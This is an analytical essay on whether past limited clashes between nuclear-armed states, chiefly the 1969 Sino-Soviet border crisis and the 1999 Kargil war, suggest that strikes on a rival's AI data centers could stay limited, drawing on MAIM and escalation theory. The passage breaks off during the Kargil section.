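# Limited military clashes between nuclear-armed states and what they show about striking AI data centers

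## The argument from past clashes to strikes on AI data centers

Nuclear-armed states have fought one another several times, and none of the fighting has led to the use of a nuclear weapon. Soviet and Chinese border troops killed each other in 1969. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, exchanged air strikes in 2019 and traded strikes on a larger scale in May 2025. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand at Galwan in 2020, and Russian forces have had repeated armed incidents with NATO members since 2015. A nuclear-armed dyad is a pair of rival states that both have nuclear weapons. A limited clash is fighting between their forces that ends without nuclear use or full-scale war.

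Past clashes between nuclear-armed states now bear on whether one such state could bomb another's AI data centers without starting a wider war. An AI data center is a building or campus full of the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI systems. The most capable systems need enormous numbers of these chips, and the chips are in a fairly small number of places, so a government that feared a rival's AI program would know roughly where to strike.

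### Why a state might attack a rival's data centers

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for expecting such attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy*, released in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. They argued that a state would fear for its survival if it saw a rival about to gain sole control of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything, and that it would sabotage the rival's project rather than wait. If every state expects that, no state gains by racing ahead alone. They named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. They also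 thought AI projects were so easy to sabotage that the leading AI powers already live under MAIM, whether or not anyone has adopted it as a policy.

The three men set out an escalation ladder, which orders hostile acts from mild to severe. A state starts with espionage, to learn what its rival is building and where. It can move on to covert sabotage, for instance by using insiders to quietly spoil a training run, and then to open cyberattacks. Kinetic strikes, meaning physical destruction by missiles, bombs or drones, come near the top.

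Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restated the MAIM proposal as three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The claims are that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone, that China will therefore attack American AI development, and that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney put their odds at about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied them to get a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. These are one analyst's judgments, not based on a data set, but they show how much the proposal depends on the American response.

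The underlying fear is that a lead in AI could grow quickly. Delaney reasons that if one country's AI systems took over the work of AI research, each improvement would speed up the next. A small lead could then turn into what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a position in which no rival can match the leader's arms. A rival that trusted the leader's intentions would still have reason to worry, because the leader might lose control of its own system, which would harm everyone. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, the RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) share this fear but reach a different conclusion. They regard an all-out race, driven by the belief that the winner takes everything, as a serious danger to the United States, and they propose making the AI industry more resilient.

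Delaney's escalation ladder starts with cyberattacks, followed by untraceable sabotage (he imagines China paying American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables), frequent assassinations of leading researchers, and conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid. Both steps above missile strikes are nuclear. The first is tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and the second is high-altitude nuclear detonations, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continental United States. He thinks China is far less likely to take the high steps than the low ones. But a government whose missiles had failed to stop the rival's program would have to fire more of them, give up, or consider a nuclear weapon.

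### The CNAS study and the bombing option

Delaney cast China as the attacker for simplicity and noted that the logic also works with the roles swapped. Jacob Stokes swapped them in *Superpowers and AGI*, a study published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and now helps to run CNAS's Indo-Pacific program. The study deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans at most tasks. One of its nine recommendations to American policymakers is a scenario exercise on the circumstances in which Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI, and how it might do so.

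An exercise is far from a plan of attack, and the same list includes diplomatic channels with China on AI. Stokes stipulates a world in which AGI exists or is imminent, but declines to judge whether or when it will come. Some press coverage missed this distinction: *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), on the technology site Futurism, and TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* both said the study assumes AGI is inevitable. Stokes also doubts that AGI would bring dominance by itself. The state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth and military power, and CNAS warns that this could sometimes prove unworkable. These doubts weaken the motive for a strike, since MAIM depends on governments believing that whoever loses the race loses nearly everything.

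Stokes lists what a "laggard state" could do about a rival's AGI, in rising order of danger. It could sabotage the system through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and Wilkins and TechRadar both quote his view that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He thinks the last option, a kinetic attack, would "carry the most escalation risk". He sees no technical obstacle to it, because conventional munitions can destroy a data center, but he writes that bombing "would cross a major threshold". A longer version of that sentence, which the forum user Hotznplotzn copied from the press coverage, adds that the United States and China have never crossed this threshold in their relations.

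A threshold in this sense is a limit on targets, weapons or territory that both sides treat as the start of a more serious level of conflict. Other states have already crossed a threshold on targets by attacking data centers. In March 2026, three days into a joint American and Israeli bombardment of Iran, Iranian forces sent drones against Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) called it the first deliberate attack on private-sector data centers in military history. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran two days later. These attacks show that striking data centers is feasible, but they are poor evidence about restraint between nuclear-armed states, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and a war was already under way.

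### The argument in steps

No one has yet struck a nuclear-armed state's AI data centers, so evidence about how that state would respond has to come from other conflicts. Clashes between nuclear-armed states are the obvious place to look. An argument from those clashes to data centers would run as follows.

1. Nuclear-armed states have attacked each other's forces, and in some cases each other's territory.
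2. The fighting stayed limited every time. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, and no full-scale war followed.
3. It stayed limited because both governments feared escalation, kept their own attacks restricted and could see the other side doing the same.
4. An attack on AI data centers could carry similar restrictions: conventional weapons, a short list of targets, a brief duration, and a clear message that the attacker intends to stop.
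5. A bounded strike of this kind on a nuclear-armed rival's data centers could therefore stay limited too.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines the historical record with the MAIM literature in the form that best supports the conclusion. It has to include an explanation of why the fighting stayed limited, because without one there would be no basis for applying the past clashes to strikes on AI data centers.

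The strength of the conclusion also depends on what "could" means. If it means only that a limited outcome is possible, the argument succeeds, because a single limited clash shows that nuclear-armed states are able to stop. But no government would order a strike just because a limited outcome was possible. It would want to know that such an outcome was likely, and how likely, and half a dozen clashes over other kinds of target are much weaker evidence for that.

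The closest parallel to this argument is in a debate about war over Taiwan. *Reconsidering Attacks on Mainland China*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, compares two views of what would follow conventional American strikes on the Chinese mainland. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, put the odds of Chinese nuclear escalation "somewhere between nil and zero". He was confident that military planners could tell China's nuclear forces from its other forces and avoid hitting the nuclear ones. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist then at Georgetown University, also thought nuclear escalation unlikely in absolute terms, but she worried about it far more than Blair did because the consequences would be so great. Blair's confidence depends on a judgment about targeting, so it applies to data centers only if Beijing regards them as just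 another non-nuclear target.

### The same history as a record of deterrence

Delaney draws nearly the opposite lesson from the nuclear age. One of his reasons for thinking that China might not attack American data centers is that nuclear deterrence has held to date, "with no major direct conflicts between nuclear-armed rivals". On this reading, leaders generally held back from striking each other's homelands because they feared escalation, and China would have the same reason not to strike data centers in Virginia or Texas.

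The two readings can agree on nearly every fact. Their disagreement is over the word "major". Someone who sees room for a bounded strike can note that the past clashes ended. Delaney emphasizes that nothing bigger has happened, and a missile attack by one great power on another's most valuable industrial sites would be bigger than any of those clashes. Kargil is an awkward case for him because many scholars count it as a war, though the two armies fought it over a strip of disputed mountains. If he is right about the record, we can learn from past clashes how small fights between nuclear-armed states end, but very little about large ones, because there have been none.

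### The stability–instability paradox

The standard explanation for why nuclear-armed states fight at all is the stability–instability paradox, which the American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in a 1961 essay. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, traces the idea back to the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely.

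Suppose that two rivals could each absorb a nuclear first strike and still destroy the other. Neither can then start an all-out nuclear war without ruining itself, and each knows that the other is in the same position. A small attack is therefore unlikely to draw a nuclear reply, because the reply would be suicidal. This stability at the nuclear level makes small attacks safer to start, so leaders with something to gain from them will start more. Snyder went further than many who cite him. He thought that under these conditions states would also feel less inhibited about a *limited* use of nuclear weapons.

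Scholars interpret the paradox in two ways, and which is right matters a good deal to a planner considering a strike on data centers. In what Johnson calls the red-line model, mutual fear caps violence, and the risk that a small attack ends in nuclear war is negligible. In the brinkmanship model, a label he takes from Christopher Watterson, there is no such cap. Every small attack carries some risk of nuclear escalation that neither side can remove, and that risk gives the attack its coercive force. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, called this the threat that leaves something to chance. A state cannot credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it, but it can take a step that might set off events no one can control, and leave the enemy to decide whether to let the danger grow.

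The history of limited clashes does not show which of the two models is right. The red-line model predicts six clashes without a nuclear explosion, but that would also be the most likely result if each clash had carried a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. Johnson sides with brinkmanship and calls the cap illusory, but his evidence consists of fictional scenarios about a war over Taiwan, which he offers as a way to test assumptions and not as proof. Snyder's own essay supports brinkmanship better. Among the events that could make a state fear the consequences of *not* striking first, Snyder listed being in danger of losing a limited conventional war.

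Stakes matter in both models. As Johnson summarises Schelling, the more a state has at stake, the more risk it will run. The paradox explains why a government might risk a fight over a border post, where neither side's survival depends on the result. In MAIM, the attacker strikes because it thinks its survival is at stake, and the victim may come to think its own survival is too.

### Conspicuous lines

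Schelling also wrote about how wars stay small once they have begun. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), he treated limited war as bargaining between enemies who cannot negotiate openly. Each side has to guess where the other will stop, knowing that the other is guessing too. They tend to settle on lines that stand out to both, such as a river, a national border, or the difference between using a type of weapon and not using it at all. In the Korean War, the Yalu River, between North Korea and China, was one such line for American bombing, and the non-use of nuclear weapons was another.

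Limits that mark only a difference of degree work poorly. Schelling's example was poison gas in the Second World War. Two enemies can settle on "no gas" without communicating, but they could hardly settle on "some gas" that way, because they would have to agree on how much, where, and against whom.

A conventional strike on data centers would respect the most conspicuous line, the one between nuclear and other weapons, but it would cross at least two others by hitting the rival's home territory and by moving from cyberattack to explosives. Delaney observes that states have come to accept cyberattacks as a normal part of rivalry, while kinetic strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects lie far outside current norms. An attacker would therefore have to offer the enemy a new stopping point. "Only the data centers that train the most advanced AI" is closer to "some gas" than to "no gas", and harder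 to recognize as a limit, because a building that trains a frontier model looks from the outside much like one that serves banks. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely bound up with economic and military power, so the victim may see a strike as more escalatory than the attacker intended. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a commentary in Chinese state media, argues that once a government can call a data center a strategic threat, it can say the same of chip plants, power grids and communications hubs.

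Delaney offers a partial answer, suggesting that an attacker who escalates slowly, beginning with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, shows the rival where its limits lie and leaves time for talks. Limits can form during a conflict as well as before it. But the attacker gives up surprise, since the cyberattacks warn the rival, which can then disperse its chips or put them underground.

### Three questions inside the word "limited"

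A claim that a strike "stayed limited" may mean that nobody used a nuclear weapon, that no full-scale war followed, or that the attacker got what it wanted without unacceptable harm to itself. People arguing about strikes on data centers switch between these meanings, but the evidence for each is different.

Nuclear use is the easiest outcome to check, and no past clash involved it. But avoiding it is a low bar. The United States and China could fight a conventional war for a year and lose a great many ships, cities' worth of infrastructure and tens of thousands of people without using nuclear weapons. Blair's "nil and zero" refers only to nuclear use.

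Full-scale war is harder to define, but it is probably the more pressing worry for a strike on data centers. Past clashes also stayed short of full-scale war, but they began over particular pieces of territory or acts of violence, and each side could stop without giving up anything it needed to survive. To apply these cases to data centers, one would have to show that a country could stop as easily after losing its leading AI facilities.

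A border clash can achieve its aim by sending a message or satisfying an angry public, and both governments can claim success. A strike under MAIM, however, has to deny the rival a capability. By Delaney's standard, it must cause a delay of at least six months, and he notes that the rival might continue in hardened underground sites or spread its training across many locations. The attacker would then have to bomb repeatedly, and the attack would no longer be limited to a single bounded strike.

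The aim of the strike also conflicts with the other two conditions. Blair and Talmadge, who disagree about much else, both seem to accept that China would be more tempted to use nuclear weapons the closer the United States came to winning a war over Taiwan. Something similar may be true of data centers. A strike that destroyed a few buildings might not start a war, but it might also leave the rival's program running. To end the program, the attacker would have to destroy the asset that both governments believed their future position depended on, which would give the victim the strongest reason to retaliate hard.

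## The Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969

The first fighting between two nuclear-armed states began in March 1969 over an uninhabited island in a frozen river. By August, Soviet officials were asking foreigners how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union never carried out the attack, but its threats are more relevant to strikes on AI data centers than the border fighting is.

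The Soviet Union and China had been allies in the 1950s, and the Soviets had promised China a prototype atomic bomb. They broke the promise in 1959, as the two Communist parties quarrelled over doctrine and who should lead the movement. China tested its own bomb in October 1964. The Soviet army then expanded its border forces from 14 divisions in 1965 to between 27 and 34 in 1969, and from 1967 it deployed nuclear missiles there with a range of 500 miles. China had about 59 divisions near the border, but they were lightly armed and lacked vehicles.

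### Two battles for Zhenbao Island

Zhenbao Island, which Russians call Damansky, lies in the Ussuri River, about 100 meters from the Chinese bank and 400 from the Soviet one. Patrols from both sides had met on such islands for years and fought with fists, clubs and fire hoses. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), a study for the American research organisation CNA, describes how these fights turned into war. In January 1968 four Chinese died in a skirmish on a nearby island. In August Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and Moscow claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. China's leader, Mao Zedong, feared his country might be next, and early in 1969 he approved an ambush. The troops had orders to fight quickly, avoid entanglement and withdraw once they had won.

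Overnight on 1–2 March about 300 Chinese soldiers crept onto the island, dug foxholes and ran a telephone line back to their command post. Late on the morning of 2 March another 20 to 30 Chinese marched across the ice in plain view, shouting Maoist slogans. Senior Lieutenant Ivan Strelnikov led a party of Soviet border guards out to order them off. The front row of Chinese, who seemed to be unarmed, scattered, and the row behind opened fire, killing Strelnikov and six others. Then the hidden soldiers joined in. After nearly two hours Soviet reinforcements drove the Chinese back to their own bank. The Soviet Foreign Ministry reported 31 dead and 14 wounded, but *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001), a collection of declassified American documents, puts the Soviet dead at about 50. The number of Chinese casualties is still unknown.

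The battle of 15 March was much bigger. Most scholars think the Soviets began it in retaliation, though little documentary evidence supports this. Some 2,000 Chinese fought for nine hours against a Soviet force with at least 50 tanks and armored personnel carriers. The Soviets flew 36 aircraft sorties, fired about 10,000 artillery rounds and used the Grad, a truck-mounted launcher with 40 rocket tubes, for the first time. Russian accounts disagree on whether the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, approved using the Grad or a commander at the border acted without permission.

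The casualty figures for this second battle are too inconsistent to show which side lost more men. The American scholar Thomas Robinson gave 60 Soviet and 800 Chinese casualties in one account, and 140 Soviet and 39 Chinese in a later one.

Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on the Chinese military, and the Chinese historian Yang Kuisong agree with Gerson that China planned the ambush of 2 March. Historians agree less about the motive. Goldstein allows that Mao may have wanted a foreign crisis to unite a country in the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution. Gerson objects that March 1969 was calmer than the years before it, so Mao had less need of a foreign enemy by then. He thinks Mao meant to deter the Soviets by giving them what he calls, drawing on Yang, a "bitter lesson".

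If he is right, the ambush was itself a limited strike. China attacked one island on one morning, with orders to withdraw, and Premier Zhou Enlai told the regional commander that this was a local border war that China did not want to expand. Soviet leaders did not recognize this restraint. They thought a government willing to attack a far stronger power might do anything, and they answered with tanks and rockets.

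After 15 March, Mao told his army to stop fighting. The Soviets kept their nuclear rocket forces in the Far East on alert until 20 March, and the next day Premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone Mao. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him.

### From radio threats to the fighting in Xinjiang

Moscow now combined offers of border talks with threats. The nuclear threats came from newspapers and Mandarin radio broadcasts, never from Soviet leaders in person. A broadcast on 15 March reminded Chinese listeners that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads and that China had nothing similar. When Western papers reported the threats, Moscow denied making any. In April Zhou dismissed the Soviet moves as an empty show of strength, and Beijing did not answer the offers of talks until late May. Its reply included a demand that Moscow first admit that the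 old border treaties were "unequal", which Moscow had always refused to do.

Soviet pressure grew over the summer. In June bomber units moved to Mongolia and Siberia, where they practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 13 August Soviet troops with tanks, armored carriers and two helicopters ambushed a Chinese force at Tielieketi in Xinjiang, at the opposite end of the border from Zhenbao, and killed 38 soldiers. A Soviet official said the aim was to show Beijing that it could not get away with further provocations. China had nuclear facilities in Xinjiang, and its leaders thought the region especially hard to defend.

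*Risking Nuclear Escalation* (Morris, 2019), a US Army monograph on the 1969 and Kargil conflicts, concludes that spreading a fight to new places (horizontal escalation) is more destabilizing than bringing in heavier weapons (vertical escalation). This fits Beijing's behavior in 1969, when Chinese leaders showed little concern about the rocket fire at Zhenbao but were alarmed by a smaller ambush in Xinjiang. However, two conflicts are weak evidence for a general rule, and the ambush followed months of other Soviet pressure, which may also have contributed to the alarm.

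### Soviet questions about an attack on China's nuclear sites

On 18 August Boris Davydov, a second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman, a mid-level official in the State Department's intelligence bureau. According to the American record, Davydov asked "point blank" what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman replied that he could not predict exactly, but that Washington would view a major conflict with considerable concern and want to keep out of it. Burr, who first published the record, identifies Davydov as a KGB officer under diplomatic cover.

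The Soviets made other approaches too. In April, Kosygin's son-in-law and another Soviet official had said in Boston that the Soviet Union would eventually have to destroy China's arsenal, even if that meant using nuclear weapons. Over the summer, Moscow also sounded out the Communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy. In the early 1960s, the Americans had themselves explored joint action with Moscow against China's nuclear program, but the Soviets had declined.

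On 27 August Richard Helms, the CIA director, told reporters that the Soviets had been asking Communist governments in Eastern Europe about an attack on China's nuclear program. He did not mention that they had also approached Washington. The same day, China's leaders set up a group under Zhou to plan how to evacuate cities and disperse critical industries. The next day they ordered a general mobilization in the border provinces.

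Historians differ on what finally convinced Beijing. Yang argues that the Xinjiang ambush shook Mao, who had agreed in July with four senior marshals that a major war was unlikely. Gerson accepts this but gives more weight to Helms's disclosure, reasoning that a threat discussed with foreign governments is more believable than one broadcast on the radio. The timing of China's orders supports Gerson. But a 5 August cable in Burr's collection shows that Zhou was already worried. He had told a Pakistani visitor that China would answer a pre-emptive attack with a war that would "know no boundaries". Helms's disclosure seems to have turned an existing fear into a national emergency.

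### The airport meeting and the October alert

Kosygin went to Hanoi in early September for Ho Chi Minh's funeral and asked the Vietnamese to pass on to Beijing his request for a meeting. Mao took several days to agree. Beijing feared that Kosygin's plane would bring Soviet commandos, as Moscow had done in Czechoslovakia, and Mao had troops moved to Beijing airport. Kosygin and Zhou met there on 11 September, without a mediator.

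Zhou began by raising the reports of a planned attack. He argued that an attack was unnecessary, since the Soviets knew how weak China's nuclear forces were and China was preoccupied with problems at home. He also warned that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and "would fight to the bitter end". Kosygin assured him that Moscow did not want war. A week later Zhou sent him a letter setting out a mutual promise that neither side's forces, including nuclear forces, would attack the other.

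The meeting reassured Chinese leaders for only a few days. Politburo members read the minutes and noticed that Kosygin had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior officials had met him on his return to the Soviet Union, and inferred that he had not been speaking for his government. Mao and his defense minister, Lin Biao, decided that the visit had been a smokescreen.

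On 16 September the *London Evening News* published an article by Victor Louis, a Soviet citizen with close KGB connections. He wrote that Soviet nuclear installations were undoubtedly aimed at China's nuclear facilities, and that if Moscow attacked Lop Nor, China's test site in Xinjiang, the world would find out only afterwards. He added that he saw no preparations for war in Moscow. The article followed the usual Soviet pattern of a threat and then a denial, but this time Beijing took the threat seriously. Mao sent elite units north, and people dug air-raid shelters in cities across the country.

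Lin expected an attack on China's National Day, 1 October. He dispersed the aircraft around Beijing, blocked runways and proposed draining a reservoir so that the Soviets could not bomb its dam. Zhou stopped the draining plan because it would have flooded the communities downstream. When nothing happened, the leaders took this as a sign that the attack was still coming. They now feared that the aircraft due to bring a Soviet delegation for border talks on 20 October might carry nuclear weapons. Mao left for Wuhan and Lin for Suzhou, and other leaders went to bunkers west of Beijing.

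On 18 October Lin put China's nuclear missile force on alert without Mao's prior approval. According to Gerson, this is the only time China has put that force on alert. The order covered a type of missile that was not yet operational, so Lin, the defense minister, apparently did not know which weapons he had. The delegation landed without incident, and the talks began.

Moscow used threats to frighten China into negotiating, but it almost certainly frightened China more than it intended. Even after Beijing had agreed to talk, the threats led to a nuclear alert that Mao had not approved in advance.

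### What is known about Soviet planning

Soviet officials' public actions and their statements to foreigners are fairly well documented, but their intentions are much harder to establish because the central archives in Moscow and Beijing remain difficult to use.

American officials had to guess why the Soviet Union was building up forces on the border. In the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment*, the US Pacific Command offered two possible reasons: a precaution against Chinese adventurism, or preparation for a pre-emptive strike on China's nuclear and missile facilities. The same divisions could have served either purpose. In an estimate of 12 August, the CIA gave "some chance" that Moscow might think it could launch such a strike. Late that month, American intelligence also saw the Soviet air force in the Far East stand down, which can precede an attack. Henry Kissinger,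 President Nixon's national security adviser, later called the stand-down "a brutal warning" at the least.

The most vivid description of the debate in Moscow comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected to the United States. He writes in his memoir that Defense Minister Andrei Grechko wanted to use multi-megaton nuclear weapons without restriction to end the Chinese threat for good. Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, replied that a massive attack would mean world war, and that a few weapons aimed at the nuclear sites would leave most of China intact and ready to fight on. Shevchenko is not an ideal witness, because he makes himself sound much less hawkish in the memoir than he did at the time. A cable of 5 September 1969 in Burr's collection records him telling an American diplomat that the Chinese were wrong to doubt Moscow's readiness to use large nuclear weapons.

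Gerson thinks Soviet planners probably studied a nuclear strike as one option among many, but he finds no evidence that the leadership ever seriously contemplated launching one. A Hoover Institution article states that Moscow was "seriously considering" a nuclear strike, which goes beyond this evidence. Goldstein suggests, and Gerson allows, that Moscow may have given more serious thought to a *conventional* attack on China's nuclear sites. CIA analysts considered a conventional air strike Moscow's most attractive military option, though still a risky one. This option is also the most similar to a limited strike on data centers, but historians know very little about how far the planning for it went.

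Davydov's question is ambiguous for the same reason. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was helping to intimidate China, testing American reactions to a real plan, or both. A government that wanted either to bluff or to attack would have had reason to ask.

### How Washington responded

The Nixon administration disagreed about what the Soviet question meant. Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon on 10 September that it was probably a curiosity, and that the chance of a strike was "substantially less than fifty-fifty". Kissinger disagreed, arguing that the Soviets would not ask such a thing lightly. He worried that Moscow was trying to make China believe the Americans were involved in the plan. On 29 September he asked Nixon to have the State Department draft guidance deploring the reports of a Soviet strike. Nixon initialed the request, but Burr could not establish whether it ever reached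 the department.

Some U.S. officials saw advantages in a Sino-Soviet war. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote that a limited war would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Others warned that a Soviet attack would strengthen Mao and destabilize Asia and Europe. The administration settled on public neutrality, while Kissinger looked for ways to lean toward China, with which he hoped to open relations.

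A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Kissinger had told the Soviet ambassador that Nixon was ready to retaliate against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases if Moscow attacked China. Gerson finds nothing in the American archives to support this. He found only one mention of nuclear forces in the planning, a recommendation to raise the alert level of American forces if the Soviets used nuclear weapons on China.

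### Why no strike came

There is a good deal of evidence that the Soviets feared a long war. Most Soviet military specialists believed that a first strike would destroy China's few nuclear weapons, so they did not expect nuclear retaliation. They were much more afraid of the Chinese army, which could invade the Soviet Far East, cut the Trans-Siberian Railroad and threaten Vladivostok. Shevchenko described the Politburo as terrified of an invasion by millions of Chinese. Beijing played on this fear by promising to answer any attack with a "people's war", a drawn-out conventional and guerrilla struggle. Gerson calls this an unusual form of deterrence, in which a state used its conventional army to ward off a nuclear strike.

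The Soviets may also have doubted that a strike would work. State Department analysts reasoned that Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon and that China could rebuild what it lost, and the CIA took a similar view. This was an American reconstruction of Soviet thinking, and no Soviet document shows that doubt was the deciding reason Moscow didn't strike. The reasoning is still sound, and it applies to data centers too.

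The evidence that the American attitude stopped the attack is weaker. Davydov received no encouragement, which would have disappointed the Soviet government if it had hoped for American approval. But historians have documented no American threat, and Stearman's reply that the United States would want to keep out was hardly a deterrent.

The remaining explanation is that Moscow did not need to strike because its threat had worked. Beijing agreed to border talks and dropped its demand that Moscow first admit that the old treaties were unequal. CIA analysts wrote in November that China had "flinched". Gerson considers this a rare success for nuclear compellence, the use of a nuclear threat to make an opponent do something it would otherwise refuse.

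This last explanation fits the Soviet diplomacy best, since Moscow had been asking for talks from late March. It is also compatible with the fear of a long war, which would have made Moscow reluctant to carry out its threat. But if Moscow never meant to attack, China's promise of a people's war deterred nothing, and we can learn little from the episode about what restrains a state that is close to striking. The episode is also hard to use as evidence about escalation, because the threatened attack never happened and its consequences can't be observed.

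The Soviet success offers only limited support for the hope that threats alone could restrain a rival's AI program, because Moscow's demand was modest. China had to send negotiators to talks, which then dragged on for decades. It did not have to give up its nuclear weapons, and in late September, at the height of the scare, it tested two more devices within a week. Under MAIM, the threat would have to make a government abandon its AI program.

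### A border fight and a strategic asset

Zhenbao was worth almost nothing to either country, while China's nuclear program was a strategic asset, something on which a state's survival or standing as a great power depends. China's leaders reacted much more strongly to the threat to the program than to the fighting over the island. After the fighting in March, Mao told his army to stop and Zhou saw little danger of a larger war. But once they believed that the Soviets might bomb the nuclear sites, they didn't wait for an attack before mobilizing the border provinces, fleeing the capital and putting their missiles on alert.

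The Chinese government also declared, in a statement of 7 October, that a raid on China's strategic sites "will be war", and that 700 million people would rise up to fight it. The statement made no exception for a raid that was small, brief or conventional. It may have been a bluff, and China, in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, might have chosen a smaller response. But a Soviet planner who hoped to keep the strike limited would have had to assume that Beijing did not mean what it said.

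China was also a nuclear power only in a technical sense. The CIA credited it with fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, while the Soviet arsenal roughly matched the American one in missiles and bombers. Mao had said in November 1968 that China was "in a sense" still a non-nuclear power. Morris lists the immaturity of the arsenals as one reason to be cautious about applying the 1969 and Kargil conflicts to future wars. China's weakness made a strike easier to contemplate in 1969, since the Soviets had little reason to fear a nuclear reply. They could hope to destroy China's nuclear program, and China had no ally ready to defend it, but they still did not attack.

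## The Kargil war of 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later they were fighting in Kashmir, which both have claimed since independence in 1947. This was the next war between two nuclear-armed states after the battles on Zhenbao Island, and it lasted 74 days, while each of those battles had lasted hours. India used more than 300 guns and dozens of combat aircraft.

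The ground fighting took place on India's side of the Line of Control, the military line dividing Indian-held from Pakistani-held Kashmir. India's government ordered its forces not to cross that line and kept the order in place until the war ended. Scholars still disagree about whether Pakistan's nuclear weapons were the reason for this restraint.

### How Pakistani troops took the heights

The mountains above the town of Kargil overlook the highway from Srinagar to Leh, which supplies Indian troops on the Siachen Glacier. India had occupied the glacier in 1984, and Pakistan's army wanted to force it out. Benjamin Lambeth writes in *Airpower at 18,000’* (2012), a study of the Indian Air Force in the war, that the Indian army normally left its highest posts, at 14,000 to 18,000 feet, for the harshest winter months. In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers moved into the empty posts on foot and by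 helicopter. According to Morris, the plan called for about 30 positions, but the troops kept advancing until they held more than 130. He estimates that 1,500 to 2,400 troops took part.

Most of them belonged to the Northern Light Infantry, a Pakistani army force used to fighting in high mountains. Many wore civilian clothes to look like Kashmiri militants, and the planners broadcast fake militant radio messages for Indian intelligence to intercept. The operation also benefited from a thaw in relations. On 21 February the two prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee of India and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan, had signed a declaration in Lahore pledging to work harder to settle the Kashmir dispute.

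General Pervez Musharraf, the Pakistani army chief, led the planning and told the air force very little. In a 2004 interview, when he was Pakistan's president, he still maintained that local fighters had carried out the operation and that the army joined only after India counterattacked. S. Paul Kapur (2008), in *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia*, reports this interview and another in which Jalil Jilani, a former Pakistani foreign ministry official, conceded that army troops had launched the incursion.

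### The Indian counterattack

Shepherds spotted the intruders on 3 May. The first Indian patrols met heavy fire, but commanders were slow to understand what they faced. On 19 May the general in charge of Indian forces in Kashmir still predicted that his troops would defeat the incursion locally. Six days later Vajpayee's security cabinet approved air strikes and a full counteroffensive.

India mobilized some 200,000 troops by Lambeth's count, although about two divisions did most of the fighting. India relied most heavily on artillery, which fired more than 250,000 rounds. The air force committed about 60 fighters and lost three aircraft in its first three days of attacks. A MiG-27's engine failed after the pilot fired his rockets at too high an altitude, and shoulder-fired missiles brought down a MiG-21 and a Mi-17 helicopter. After that, India stopped using armed helicopters, and its fighters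 stayed 6,000 to 8,000 feet above the ridges.

Infantry had to retake the peaks one at a time, usually climbing at night. At Tololing Ridge, which threatened the highway, two battalions attacked for nine days and failed. A second attack, with three battalions and 120 guns, succeeded on 13 June according to Lambeth, or 20 June according to Morris. This victory was the turning point because it showed that soldiers could recapture the high ground. On 17 June Indian jets destroyed the intruders' main supply camp, and in early July the infantry took Tiger Hill. Sharif agreed to withdraw his forces when he met President Clinton at Blair House in Washington on 4 July. India cleared the last pockets of intruders by 26 July.

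Even the Indian death toll varies between sources. Lambeth's study gives an official count of 471 soldiers killed and 1,060 wounded, but his article published the same month, *Air War at the Top of the World* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012), gives 527 killed and 1,363 wounded. Pakistan's losses are far less certain. Indian sources claimed more than 700 Pakistani dead, while Morris gives a range of 350 to 1,700 casualties.

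### The order not to cross the Line of Control

At the cabinet meeting on 25 May, Air Chief Marshal Anil Tipnis asked whether his aircraft could cross the Line of Control (LoC) while attacking targets on India's side. Vajpayee answered, "No. No crossing the LoC."

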